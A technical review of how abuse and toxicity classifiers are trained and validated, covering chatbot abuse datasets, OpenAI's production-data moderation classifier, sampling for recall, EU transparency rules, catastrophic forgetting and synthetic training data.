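Classifiers trained on social media may encounter unfamiliar forms of abuse in conversations with AI systems. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) studied messages to three systems: Alana, a voice-based social chatbot; CarbonBot, which encouraged people to offset their flights; and a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 messages, with at least three labels for each.

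Users aimed 92% of the abuse at the system. In OLID, the dataset of offensive tweets, less than half of the abuse was aimed at the person the writer was talking to. The chat messages were also much shorter than tweets or Wikipedia comments. Sexual harassment was the most common type of abuse, at 40%, followed by sexism at 19%.

Only the CarbonBot messages show a natural rate of abuse, because the researchers labelled all 1,515 of them. About 7% of the labels marked a message as abusive. The researchers used keywords to choose conversations from the other two systems, which raised the rate to 27% for Alana and 21% for ELIZA.

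Cercas Curry and colleagues trained BERT on several datasets and tested it on held-out messages from all three systems. Macro-F1 was 89 out of 100 after training on the chat messages and 38 after training on OLID. With Wikipedia comments, it was 84 when the training set was about as large as the chat data and 88 when it was around 40 times larger, so a very large dataset from another setting worked nearly as well as the chat data. Perspective scored 74 without retraining.

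Training BERT on the CarbonBot messages alone gave a score of 43, about what a classifier that never flags anything would score. The training split had only about 55 abusive messages, evidently too few to learn from.

*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 opening messages that users sent to Vicuna, a chatbot built on a large language model, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of these, 7.1% are toxic. "Toxic" here includes abuse of people as well as other undesired content and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules.

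They tested existing detectors and also fine-tuned RoBERTa on different datasets. The figures are percentages.

| Detector or training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| RoBERTa, ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
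| RoBERTa, ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Training on messages from the same chatbot raised F1 by more than 20 points over the next best dataset, ConvAbuse, even though ConvAbuse's messages were sent to much older systems and had a different kind of content. The effect of leaving a form of abuse out of the training data is clearest for jailbreaks. A classifier trained on comments by Wikipedia editors, who have no reason to write jailbreaks, caught fewer than 5% of the jailbreaks.

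Some of the detectors' low recall comes from their thresholds. In a trial on 720 messages, Lin and colleagues found that messages with higher scores from Perspective and OpenAI's tool were generally more likely to be toxic, though no threshold separated toxic from non-toxic messages well. An operator with a validation set of chat messages could have chosen a much lower threshold for Perspective and caught more than the 2.7% of toxic messages it caught at its recommended 0.7, but with more false alarms.

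ToxicChat does not test detectors at the natural rate of toxicity. To save work, it treats 4,668 messages with very low Perspective scores as harmless without anyone reading them, and it leaves them out of the scoring. Precision could be lower on the full stream of messages, because detectors may flag some of the omitted ones. The omission probably helps Perspective, since it would have missed any toxic messages among those 4,668.

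Both studies also tested whether giving classifiers more of the conversation improved their scores. Adding the chatbot's reply raised F1 on ToxicChat from 72.1 to 72.6, and adding the system's previous message left BERT's score on ConvAbuse at 89. These classifiers gained almost nothing from the context, even though the ConvAbuse annotators had seen earlier turns and their labels could reflect them.

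## What operators found when they used production data

An operator can sample everything users send and label it under its own rules, but few operators have published what they learned from this. The most detailed account is *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It describes how OpenAI used production data, meaning text from live use, to train a classifier that checks the inputs and outputs of its language models. The classifier scores each text for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and for three severe subcategories, including hateful threats. Self-harm is not abuse, but it is also rare in live traffic, so it poses the same problem for developers.

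### How OpenAI chose what to label

OpenAI's developers begin with a large random sample of production traffic. They mask personal information and score every item with the current classifier. They then select items for annotators to label. They pick some at random, some from those that score above a threshold in some category, because these are likely to break the rules, and some that score close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. The developers add the labelled items to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

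The random stream protects against confident mistakes, which is also why Liu recommended drawing part of a sample without regard to score. If a new coded insult scores 0.02, only the random stream could pick it, because the score is too low for the high-score stream and too far from 0.5 for the uncertainty stream. Random items also keep ordinary text in the training data, which would otherwise be mostly borderline cases.

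This protection is weak when abuse is rare. Markov and colleagues compared their three streams with purely random selection, starting from 6,000 public examples and labelling about 2,000 production items per round. Random selection found about three hateful items per round (0.17%), compared with about 62 (3.09%) for the three streams. Average precision also improved more with the three streams in every category, which agrees with NaijaHate's result on Nigerian tweets. But a random stream that supplies only part of each 2,000 items will rarely catch a new form of abuse.

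The developers also use each item's metadata to even out the selection. A group 100 times as large as another contributes only about ten times as many items. This adds variety, but the labelled items no longer appear in their natural proportions, so anyone using them to estimate live performance would have to correct for each item's chance of selection.

### What production labels added

In another experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on three datasets and tested them on the same validation set of production items. The first dataset had about 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third added a further 60,000 labelled production items. The table gives average precision.

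| Category | Public examples | Plus synthetic examples | Plus production items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Average of all eight categories | 0.385 | 0.458 | 0.713 |

The production items raised the average by 0.255, more than three times as much as a slightly larger number of synthetic examples. That comparison is unfair outside the hate categories, because the synthetic examples had a narrow purpose and could not be expected to help much with self-harm. Earlier versions of the classifier had rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, so the researchers filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object.

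The production data was also labelled under OpenAI's own definitions, so some of the gain may come from learning OpenAI's rules rather than its users' language. Definitions clearly affect these scores. OpenAI's classifier did better than Perspective on hateful content in public text labelled under OpenAI's rules (0.80 to 0.69), but worse on Jigsaw's toxic comments (0.93 to 0.98). However, OpenAI's annotators had also labelled some of the 90,000 public examples, so the classifier trained on public data had learned from some labels that followed OpenAI's rules.

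### Using production text without labels

A technique called domain-adversarial training helps to separate the effect of language from that of definitions, because it uses production text without any labels. It trains three components together. A feature extractor turns each text into a vector, a classifier predicts the categories from that vector, and a critic gives the vector a single number. The critic learns to make its average number for public texts differ as much as possible from its average for production texts:

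Critic's gap = | average over public texts − average over production texts |

The extractor learns to keep this gap small while still letting the classifier predict the labels:

Minimise: classification error + λ × (largest gap the critic can find)

Markov and colleagues set λ to 0.01. If the critic cannot distinguish public text from production text, the classifier has to rely on features the two share, which should make what it learns from public examples more useful in production.

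With 100,000 unlabelled production items, this technique raised average precision across the eight categories by 0.147 when all the labelled examples were public. For self-harm, average precision rose from 0.063 to 0.281. These gains cannot come from OpenAI's definitions, since the production items had no labels. A substantial part of the gap between public and production data therefore came from the texts themselves. The production texts were often much longer than the public examples and contained instructions with worked examples for a language model.

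The average benefit fell to 0.075 once the training data included synthetic examples, and to 0.015 once they included labelled production items. With those items, the classifier could learn directly from production text and had less need to infer from public text what would carry over. For hateful content, the technique lowered the score from 0.843 to 0.818. The researchers suspect that it could not find features that worked very well for both sources, so forcing the two sources to look alike discarded useful information.

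### How the validation set was drawn

The validation set had about 5,500 production items. A random sample of that size would contain very little abuse.

| Category | Share of randomly selected items | Expected number in 5,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.55% | 30 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 26 |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 9 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 5 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 2 |

An average precision of 0.851 for hateful threats would mean almost nothing if it were based on two examples. In the main text, Markov and colleagues describe the set only as samples from production traffic, but the scores suggest that it contained more abuse than a random sample would. The best classifier for Nigerian tweets had an average precision of only 0.34 when hate speech was about as rare as in a random sample, although that was a different task.

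If OpenAI also used its three streams to choose the validation items, about 170 would be hateful and 37 would be hateful threats. That is enough to compare classifiers, but the scores would not show how well they perform on live traffic. A classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall on such a set would have a precision of about 18% on live traffic, where 0.17% of items are hateful, if its error rates stayed the same. Its actual precision would probably be somewhat higher, because the streams favour harmless items that look abusive.

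Choosing validation items by score would also leave out most abuse that the earlier classifier had confidently labeled harmless. All the classifiers were tested on the same items, so the large advantage of production labels is still credible, but their recall on live traffic is unknown. Repeated text may also have inflated the test results, since a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may send the same instructions thousands of times.

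Operators with production data still needed to test their classifiers deliberately. When OpenAI's staff tried to provoke errors before a release, they found that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", apparently because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It also had trouble with "I hate black cats!"

### Abuse that never reaches a reviewer

Many of an operator's existing labels come from posts that a classifier flagged or a user reported. This creates a selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which items get a label. Suppose users write 1,000 abusive posts, the classifier flags 700 of them and users report another 50. The operator's records contain 750 abusive posts, so the classifier's recall appears to be 93% when it is actually 70%. If the other 250 posts share a coded term, the records contain no example of it, and a classifier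 trained on those records may learn that such posts are harmless.

User reports only partly fill this gap. People who enjoy abusive content have no reason to report it, and a post in a small group may reach only a few people. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

Such records can still set limits on a classifier's performance. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, derive these limits. If a platform removes D posts and later confirms C reports of violating posts that it had left up, then

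Recall ≤ D / (D + C)

With 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed reports, recall is at most 87.7%. It could be far lower, because C leaves out everything that nobody reported. If 47,000 appeals against those removals succeeded, precision would be at most 95.3%. The formulas require that D include every removal of violating content of the relevant kind, and that the confirmed reports and successful appeals reflect real mistakes. A platform can never use the formulas to show that it is doing well, since fewer reports may only mean that users have given up reporting.

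Measuring recall requires checking posts that the system did not label. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, could do this from outside because the social network Bluesky publishes its posts and moderation labels. Precision was good, as they agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But in 1,000 random posts, the service had labelled only 22.2% of those the researchers judged harmful. An operator who checked only labelled posts would have missed this poor recall.

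The recall figure is imprecise, since 1,000 random posts are unlikely to include many harmful ones. If 45 were harmful, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. The figure also covers all kinds of harm, and about two thirds of the labelled posts the researchers collected were pornography, so recall for abuse alone could be quite different.

The audit also shows that labels for abuse can arrive slowly. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for pornography but 8.4 days for posts labelled "rude", and Singh and colleagues take the longer delay as a sign of human review. If a developer collected training data a week after posting, more than half of the posts that eventually received the "rude" label would still be unlabelled, and the developer might treat them as harmless.

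Some developers look for missed content near the content they have already caught. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a 2026 evaluation on Bluesky posts, includes a test set of 1,000 unlabelled posts that most resemble labelled ones. When the filter on Roblox, a gaming platform, blocks a user's attempt to share personal information but lets that user's next messages through, Roblox samples those messages because the user may have found a way around the filter. Both methods should find far more misses than random selection would, but developers still need a random sample to cover abuse that resembles nothing the system has caught and comes from users it has never blocked, which neither method is likely to find.

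### What other operators report

Roblox describes its evaluation data in more detail than most companies. In *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale*, Roblox (2025) warns that a model can score well on an easy evaluation set and then fail in production. Its data come from experts' hand-picked examples, items that confused earlier models, deliberate attacks, overturned appeals, user reports and text written by language models. Staff then split the collection into training and evaluation sets. The evaluation set has plenty of difficult cases and current slang, but Roblox's choices determine how much of each it contains, so it can help compare models but cannot show how often a model is wrong on ordinary chat.

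*Open Sourcing Roblox PII Classifier* (Roblox, 2025) reports scores for a classifier that detects personal information, such as phone numbers and usernames on other platforms. Personal information is not abuse, but users disguise it in similar ways. The paper compares the classifier with five other models on a public dataset and on more than 47,000 samples from Roblox's own platform. Roblox's classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on the Roblox data and 0.45 on the public data. Among the other five, Piiranha was easily the best on the public data, at 0.33, so a developer choosing among them on that data would have picked it, but three of the others beat it on the Roblox data. Part of the reason is that Roblox also counts requests for personal information, which the public labels do not cover.

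On an internal test set, the classifier found 98% of potential violations with a false positive rate of 1%. Roblox users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day, so a 1% rate on all of them would mean about 61 million false alarms a day. The company's samplers for training data deliberately avoid innocuous conversations, so the harmless messages in the test set may well be harder to classify than ordinary ones. If so, the test set is not a representative sample of production traffic, even if its messages came from production.

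Roblox also concluded that production data alone were not enough for training, because a model would learn the most common requests and do worse on rare ones. It therefore added synthetic messages and examples from staff who tried to evade the filter.

Other operators match their evaluation to live use by weighting it. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports a recall of 61% at a false positive rate of 1%, with each language weighted by its share of voice chat. This weighting makes the average more relevant to Roblox, but it corrects only for the mix of languages and can hide poor results in a language that few users speak. In its work on age checks, Roblox (2026) reweights training and evaluation data because users who complete a strong check differ from the rest. Weights like these help only with differences that the operator has measured.

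At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues go further by drawing a new probability sample of viewed content every day. In production, using risk scores to guide the sampling raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. New items without a score get a typical one, so that they can still enter the sample. The team also checks the language model that labels the sample against human reviewers, using items drawn by the same method. A test set chosen for convenience could misstate the model's error rates if difficult content also tended to get more views. Pinterest does not publish the resulting prevalence figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each type of violation its classifiers miss.

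Google's evidence concerns training more than validation. According to joejoe1313's (2025) summary of *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Google researchers replaced about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels on examples near the classifier's decision boundary. Agreement between a 3.25-billion-parameter language model and experts then improved by 55% to 65%. Both the choice of examples and the label quality changed, so the summary does not show which mattered more. Examples near the boundary are also a poor basis for estimating recall, for the same reason that OpenAI needed a random stream.

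### What EU law makes platforms disclose

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues objected that the Act doesn't specify which data or correct labels to measure accuracy against. The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) is more specific, requiring companies to give separate figures for accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and to describe how they calculated them. The largest platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language.

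The rules therefore nominally cover recall, but the template refers to recall "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because removed content includes none of the abuse that the system missed. The template also doesn't require a random sample of the posts left up. A company might divide its automated removals by all its removals and call the result recall, which would ignore any abuse that neither its software nor its moderators found. The company would have to disclose that method, so a careful reader could spot the problem.

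Agarwal and colleagues point out that a company could also define accuracy as the share of decisions that users did not successfully appeal, and then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. They add that the rules do not require companies to set a target in advance, so a published figure cannot show that a company missed one.

Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the Act's regular reports mostly count removals and appeals, and that the accuracy information in them so far is essentially meaningless. The template now names precision and recall, so his criticism of the required metrics is too broad, but those figures would still be of little use to readers unless they were measured on a sound sample. The first reports in the new format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under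 the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

The template also requires a measure of users' exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of all views. A platform that estimates this from a random sample of views has labelled some of the content its classifiers missed, and could use those labels to estimate recall.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta estimates this from samples that people label, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. The figures cover most enforcement under all its rules, so precision for abuse alone could be higher or lower. In an earlier report, Meta wrote that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. That is consistent with an error in roughly one removal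 out of 11, because Meta removes less than 1% of content. Readers cannot calculate recall from these figures, even with Meta's prevalence figures, which measure exposure by counting views rather than posts.

### Privacy limits on live data

Live text can contain names, addresses and private conversations, so operators restrict how they use it. OpenAI obtains consent from customers whose data it uses to train its moderation models, and lets them opt out. It did not release its production test data, for privacy and legal reasons. Pinterest's labellers see content and information about it but not users' identities, and the company limits who can access its samples and how long it keeps them.

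These protections make validation harder. Customers who opt out may handle more sensitive subjects than the rest, and even a random sample would miss their traffic. Masking can hide evidence of abuse, such as a person's home address posted to encourage harassment. Outside researchers also cannot check a result like OpenAI's on the original data.

Time limits on storage conflict most directly with tests for drift, which need old posts as well as new ones. An operator that deletes samples after three months can keep the old scores and labels to track how a classifier performed over several years. But it cannot run a new classifier on last year's posts, or ask moderators to relabel them after the rules change.

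## Experiments on updating classifiers as abuse changes

An operator that regularly labels live content will eventually find abuse that its classifier misses. The usual remedy is more training, but a retrained classifier can lose abilities the old one had. An update therefore needs validation as much as a first release does.

### The update cycle

An operator can divide the work into six steps.

1. Sample live content. Part of the sample has to be random, to show how often the classifier is wrong. The rest can be posts chosen for training.
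2. Label the sample under the current rules, and mix in some posts that moderators labelled in earlier periods. If the old posts now get different labels, the rules have changed, or the way people apply them has.
3. Compare recall and the false positive rate with those of the last period.
4. Decide whether to retrain. If the classifier still ranks posts well, a new threshold may be enough. A new form of abuse calls for new examples, and a new rule calls for relabelling old ones.
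5. Test the retrained version on old and new forms of abuse separately.
6. Release it if it does well on live posts that played no part in the earlier steps.

Steps 3 and 6 need fresh random samples, because only current posts can show how the classifier performs now. The relabelling in step 2 and the test on old forms in step 5 need a fixed set of posts. When two versions classify the same posts under the same labels, any difference in their scores comes from the classifiers. To test on new forms, step 5 needs recent examples that developers have kept out of training.

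A fixed set can also hold far more examples of a rare form of abuse than any one random sample, because an operator can collect them over years. But the operator has to update its labels when the rules change, and developers who repeatedly use it to choose models will gradually overfit to it.

Step 4 is harder than it sounds because measured recall varies by chance. Suppose the random sample from each period contains 100 abusive posts, and measured recall falls from 70% to 60%. The margin of error on that fall is about 13 points, so the classifier may not have got worse.

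### Whether to drop old training data

The simplest way to retrain is to start again with all the data labelled so far. A sliding window, which Justen and colleagues list among the simplest ways of adapting to drift, gradually drops the oldest data. This removes labels that follow outdated rules but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

The study of Italian tweets from 2018 and 2019 tried both. The table gives the average of the monthly macro-F1 scores for the four test months, November to February.

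| Training data | AlBERTo | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from 2015 to 2017 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| The previous month only | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| All months since September 2018 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| All months since September 2018, plus the 2015 to 2017 tweets | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Training on any of the three sets with recent tweets worked better than training on the old tweets alone, and the differences among the three were much smaller. Keeping all the recent months was slightly better than keeping one, and adding the old tweets slightly hurt AlBERTo, but gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

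This design also favours short windows, because it tests each classifier only on the following month. Abuse that increases around an annual event would drop out of a one-month window long before the next event. A fixed set with examples from the last event would reveal the loss, but a test on the following month's posts would not.

### How forgetting happens and how to measure it

Retraining on all the data takes computing time and requires old posts that an operator may have had to delete. Continuing to train the existing classifier on new examples alone takes less computing time. But this changes weights that the classifier also uses to detect older forms of abuse, and nothing in the procedure penalises new mistakes on those forms. The classifier can therefore get worse at detecting them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

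Let a(t, i) be the score on form i after training round t, and let T be the last round. Then

Forgetting = average over forms of [highest a(t, i) in any round − a(T, i)]

If recall on antisemitic abuse was 80% after the second round and 55% after the fifth, that form contributes 25 points to the measure of forgetting. The calculation requires testing the classifier after every round on a fixed set of labelled examples of each form. Low forgetting does not by itself show that a classifier works well, because a classifier that never learned to detect a form would also show little forgetting.

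Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media*, studied forgetting with tweets from 42 groups that the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as hate groups. They sorted the groups into 15 ideologies and trained a model, one ideology at a time, to identify which group posted each tweet. After training on the fifth ideology, the model scored zero on the first four. BERT, a larger model, did no better.

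### What replay preserves

Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, refers to methods that train a model on a series of tasks while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. One such method, replay, reduces forgetting by storing some old examples and mixing them into each new round of training.

Qian and colleagues limited storage to 1,000 tweets, divided equally among the ideologies seen so far. Their own method selects representative tweets instead of random ones. It also stores a summary of how the model represented each tweet when it was stored, and penalises the model in later training if its representations move away from that summary. The table gives micro-F1 out of 100, a score that pools all the tweets in a task and so depends mostly on the groups that tweet most.

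| Training method | After 5 ideologies | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tweets only | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| New tweets, with a penalty for changing weights that mattered earlier | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Replay of random tweets | 44 | 16 | 15 |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| All tweets together | 67 | 37 | 39 |

Random replay worked well at first but poorly later, when each ideology had fewer than 100 stored tweets. The new method performed much better on average, but its score on the first ideology fell almost to zero, whichever ideology came first. An operator who tracked only overall recall could miss a similar drop in recall on the oldest form of abuse.

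Surprisingly, the method beat training on all the tweets together. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model trained in sequence always does well on the newest ideology. But one ideology out of 15 can add at most 6.7 points to the average, so this could explain the 6-point gap only if joint training had failed almost completely on that ideology. Joint training may have worked badly here. The macro-F1 scores, which count every group equally, were 5 or below for both methods after the last ideology.

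The bigger limitation is that the task requires a model to tell groups apart, and a model that confuses two neo-Nazi groups might still recognise both as hateful. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (Senarath and Purohit, 2025) has the same problem. It trained BERT on hate against one target after another and treated hate against each target as a separate class. These are its results, in percent, for comments from news sites, with five targets and 500 stored comments.

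| Training method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (accuracy) | Final AUC | Forgetting (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New comments only | 12.9 | 77.3 | 61.0 | 32.9 |
| Replay of random comments | 64.2 | 17.3 | 83.7 | 5.0 |
| Replay with reworded copies | 76.2 | 3.5 | 85.8 | 2.3 |

The accuracy figures exaggerate the decline a moderator would notice. A classifier that labelled every comment as being about disability, the last target, and got 65% of the disability comments right would have an average accuracy of 13%, yet it might still separate hateful from harmless comments fairly well. The loss in AUC was less than half the loss in accuracy, though still serious, and replay prevented most of it.

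To make the reworded copies, Senarath and Purohit replaced words with related ones from Wiktionary, a crowd-written dictionary that lists a lot of slang. Choosing replacements at random gave almost the same accuracy (75.9%) as choosing them by whether a word's definition was hateful, which they had expected to help. Much of the benefit may therefore come from replaying more material, and repeating the stored comments unchanged would have been a useful comparison.

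*Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning* (Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to an operator's problem, because each of its 84 tasks is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment contains a personal attack. Omrani and colleagues trained BART, a language model similar in size to BERT, on the larger tasks in the order the datasets were published, then gave it 16 examples of each remaining task. The table gives average AUC.

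| Training method | Each task just after training on it | The same tasks at the end | Unseen tasks, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Continual learning (BiHNet-Reg) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| All tasks together | – | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Plain sequential training left the model barely better than chance on the earlier tasks. BiHNet-Reg, which generates a separate set of small add-on layers for each task and penalises changes to the earlier sets, prevented about three quarters of that lost performance. Training on all the tasks together preserved more of it and did equally well on unseen tasks. So an operator that still has its old posts, with labels that follow the current rules, has little reason to prefer a lifelong-learning method, except to save computing time. Replay makes much more sense for an operator that must delete most of its posts but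 may keep a small, varied store of them.

### How many labels an update needs

In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) estimated how few labels a classifier needs when active learning chooses which items to label. They simulated this on two already labeled datasets, Wikipedia comments and Founta's tweets, by hiding each item's label until the item was chosen. Each pool of items to choose from had 20,000 items, of which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. They first trained the classifier on 20 examples found with keywords, then repeatedly added the 50 items it was least confident about and retrained it from scratch.

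A small version of RoBERTa needed 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the macro-F1 it achieved when trained on all 20,000. On Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, its macro-F1 eventually reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 when it was trained on the full pool. Kirk and colleagues attribute the advantage to a more balanced labelled set, because the method picked out abusive items and the share of abuse in the set moved towards half.

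Pretraining is a large part of why so few labels were needed. On the Wikipedia pools with less abuse, active learning saved 100 to 150 labels compared with random selection, so random selection also needed only a few hundred. The target of 90% of the full-data macro-F1 is also easier to reach than it sounds. With 5% abuse, a program that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of 0.49. The target was 0.73 and the full-data score was 0.81, so reaching the target takes only about three quarters of the improvement that using every label gives over flagging nothing.

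The pools also had a much higher proportion of abuse than live traffic. Even the sparsest had 1,000 abusive items, while 20,000 posts from a site with 0.3% abuse would have about 60. Kirk and colleagues add that the abuse in both datasets is mostly explicit, which may make it easy to learn from few examples. Least-confidence selection tends to miss implicit abuse that a classifier confidently labels as non-abusive, so Nejadgholi and colleagues chose examples by explicitness instead.

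Kirk and colleagues needed a separate test set of 5,000 labelled items to find out that 170 training labels were enough. If updates need so little training data, operators can spend most of their labelling budget on random samples for validation.

### Synthetic examples of a new topic

When an event sets off a new kind of hostility, an operator may want to update its classifier before it has collected any live examples. *PersonaHate* tests whether language models can supply examples instead. It used GPT-4o to infer a description of the likely writer from each of about 306,000 hateful 4chan posts. It added general descriptions of people from another collection, then asked eight language models to write what such a person might privately think of a given group. Six systems, including some of the same models, labelled the results, and a text counted as hateful if at least four labelled it hateful.

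For the test on new topics, they replaced the group with a topic and produced 540 labelled examples, half of them hateful. The six topics came from an existing benchmark of real posts. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Classifier | Anti-Asian | Age | Masks | Vaccines | Capitol riot | Ukraine war | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 86 | 52 | 39 | 55 | 58 | 82 | 70 |
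| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 82 | 41 | 30 | 35 | 27 | 72 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 67 | 50 | 58 | 60 | 55 | 65 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the 540 examples | 84 | 69 | 70 | 73 | 74 | 78 | 77 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77 | 43 | 41 | 57 | 42 | 60 | 61 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on the 540 examples | 80 | 62 | 68 | 72 | 65 | 77 | 73 |

Cardiff-RoBERTa is an open classifier trained on 13 hate speech datasets. With 540 examples that nobody had to write or label by hand, both it and Llama improved on every topic. They improved most on the topics where they had been weak.

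Part of the gain in F1 could still be a threshold effect. Training on a set in which half the posts are hateful can make a classifier more likely to flag any post about masks or vaccines, which raises F1 if it previously flagged too few. AUC, or recall at a fixed false positive rate, would show whether the classifiers also got better at distinguishing hateful posts from harmless ones on the same topic.

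Live examples also already existed when the experiment took place. The topics date from the pandemic, the 2021 Capitol riot and the war in Ukraine, and the models that wrote the examples came later, so their training text probably included plenty of discussion of these events. It would include less about an event that began last week. Someone also had to name the topics. The method can generate examples of a form of abuse that people have identified, but a coded insult that no one at the company has heard of will not be in the prompt.

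The researchers also trained classifiers on the full set of 67,452 synthetic texts about 34 groups. Further training the four existing detectors on these texts raised F1 by an average of 8.3 points on HateBenchSet, which language models also wrote, but by only about 0.5 points on the three benchmarks of human posts. This suggests that gains on synthetic text may not carry over to live traffic. However, Llama 3.1 8B, which was not a dedicated hate speech classifier, gained 7 to 8 points on each of the human benchmarks, so synthetic texts seem to help most when a model has had little training on the task.

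Human annotators judged 59% of the synthetic texts to be human-written. *PersonaHate* warns that such data may not fully capture real hate speech, so it tests on benchmarks built by others. An operator should likewise keep synthetic texts out of the random sample it uses for validation, because they contain only what someone thought to request, in proportions that someone chose.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

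Some newer classifiers take the rules as part of their input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), a language model with downloadable weights, takes the operator's written policy along with each post and determines whether the post breaks the policy. If the operator edits the policy, the model applies the new version in its next decision.

This is a strong argument against retraining when the rules change. A conventional classifier has the old rule built into its weights, so changing the rule means relabelling examples and retraining. With a policy-reading classifier, an operator that decides to protect people from abuse over their age can add a sentence to the policy the same afternoon. The edit doesn't change the weights, so it cannot cause catastrophic forgetting, and the operator can undo it if it works badly.

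The results for prompted models in the *PersonaHate* table may depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The paper's labelling prompt defined hate speech as hatred based on race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or origin. GPT-4o-mini and Claude did well on the two topics that concern nationality or ethnicity and much worse on age, masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot, which the definition does not mention. If the models classified posts under the same definition, many of their misses came from correctly applying an incomplete definition, and adding the missing categories might have fixed them.

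The paper attributes the uneven scores to low recall on the newer topics, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's 3% recall on posts about age. This figure is inconsistent with the model's published F1 of 35% on the same topic, because 3% recall limits F1 to less than 6%. The general pattern appears in several models, but the exact recall figures are doubtful.

Training on 540 examples raised Llama's score from 61% to 77%. This doesn't show that examples work better than instructions, because the examples were about the six topics and the definition was not. A fair comparison would give the untrained model a policy that describes each topic and test it on the same posts.

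Prompt edits can also make a classifier worse. The prompt's broad wording may have contributed to GPT-5.1's very low precision in the 2026 Twitter audit, and a sentence added to catch coded insults may similarly lead a classifier to flag ordinary complaints. Every edit therefore needs the same tests as a retrained model, on a fixed set to check that the classifier still catches old forms of abuse and on fresh posts to count new false alarms.

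The more basic objection is that policy writers cannot name a form of abuse that nobody has noticed. A general ban on attacking Jews covers the use of "skype" as a slur, but the classifier must still recognize that the word refers to Jews. It may do so if its training text explained the code or if the rest of the post makes the meaning plain. If the code is new and the post is short, it will probably interpret the word literally. Moderators can add a code to the policy much faster than developers could retrain a model, but they first have to find it through user reports or by labelling random posts that the classifier had cleared.

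### When someone else updates the classifier

An operator that uses another company's classifier does not control when the classifier changes. The best-documented case is Perspective API, which Jigsaw retrained without announcing every update. Researchers who got different scores from one year to the next could not tell from Perspective itself whether people were writing differently or the model had changed.

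A site faces the same problem if its software rejects comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 and the number of rejections halves in a week. Users may have calmed down, or the provider may have released a model that gives lower scores. The site can find out by keeping a few thousand of its own labelled comments and scoring them again every week. Those comments never change, so if their scores move, the model has changed. The site can then use the labels to check whether the new model is better or worse for its purposes and where the threshold should now be.

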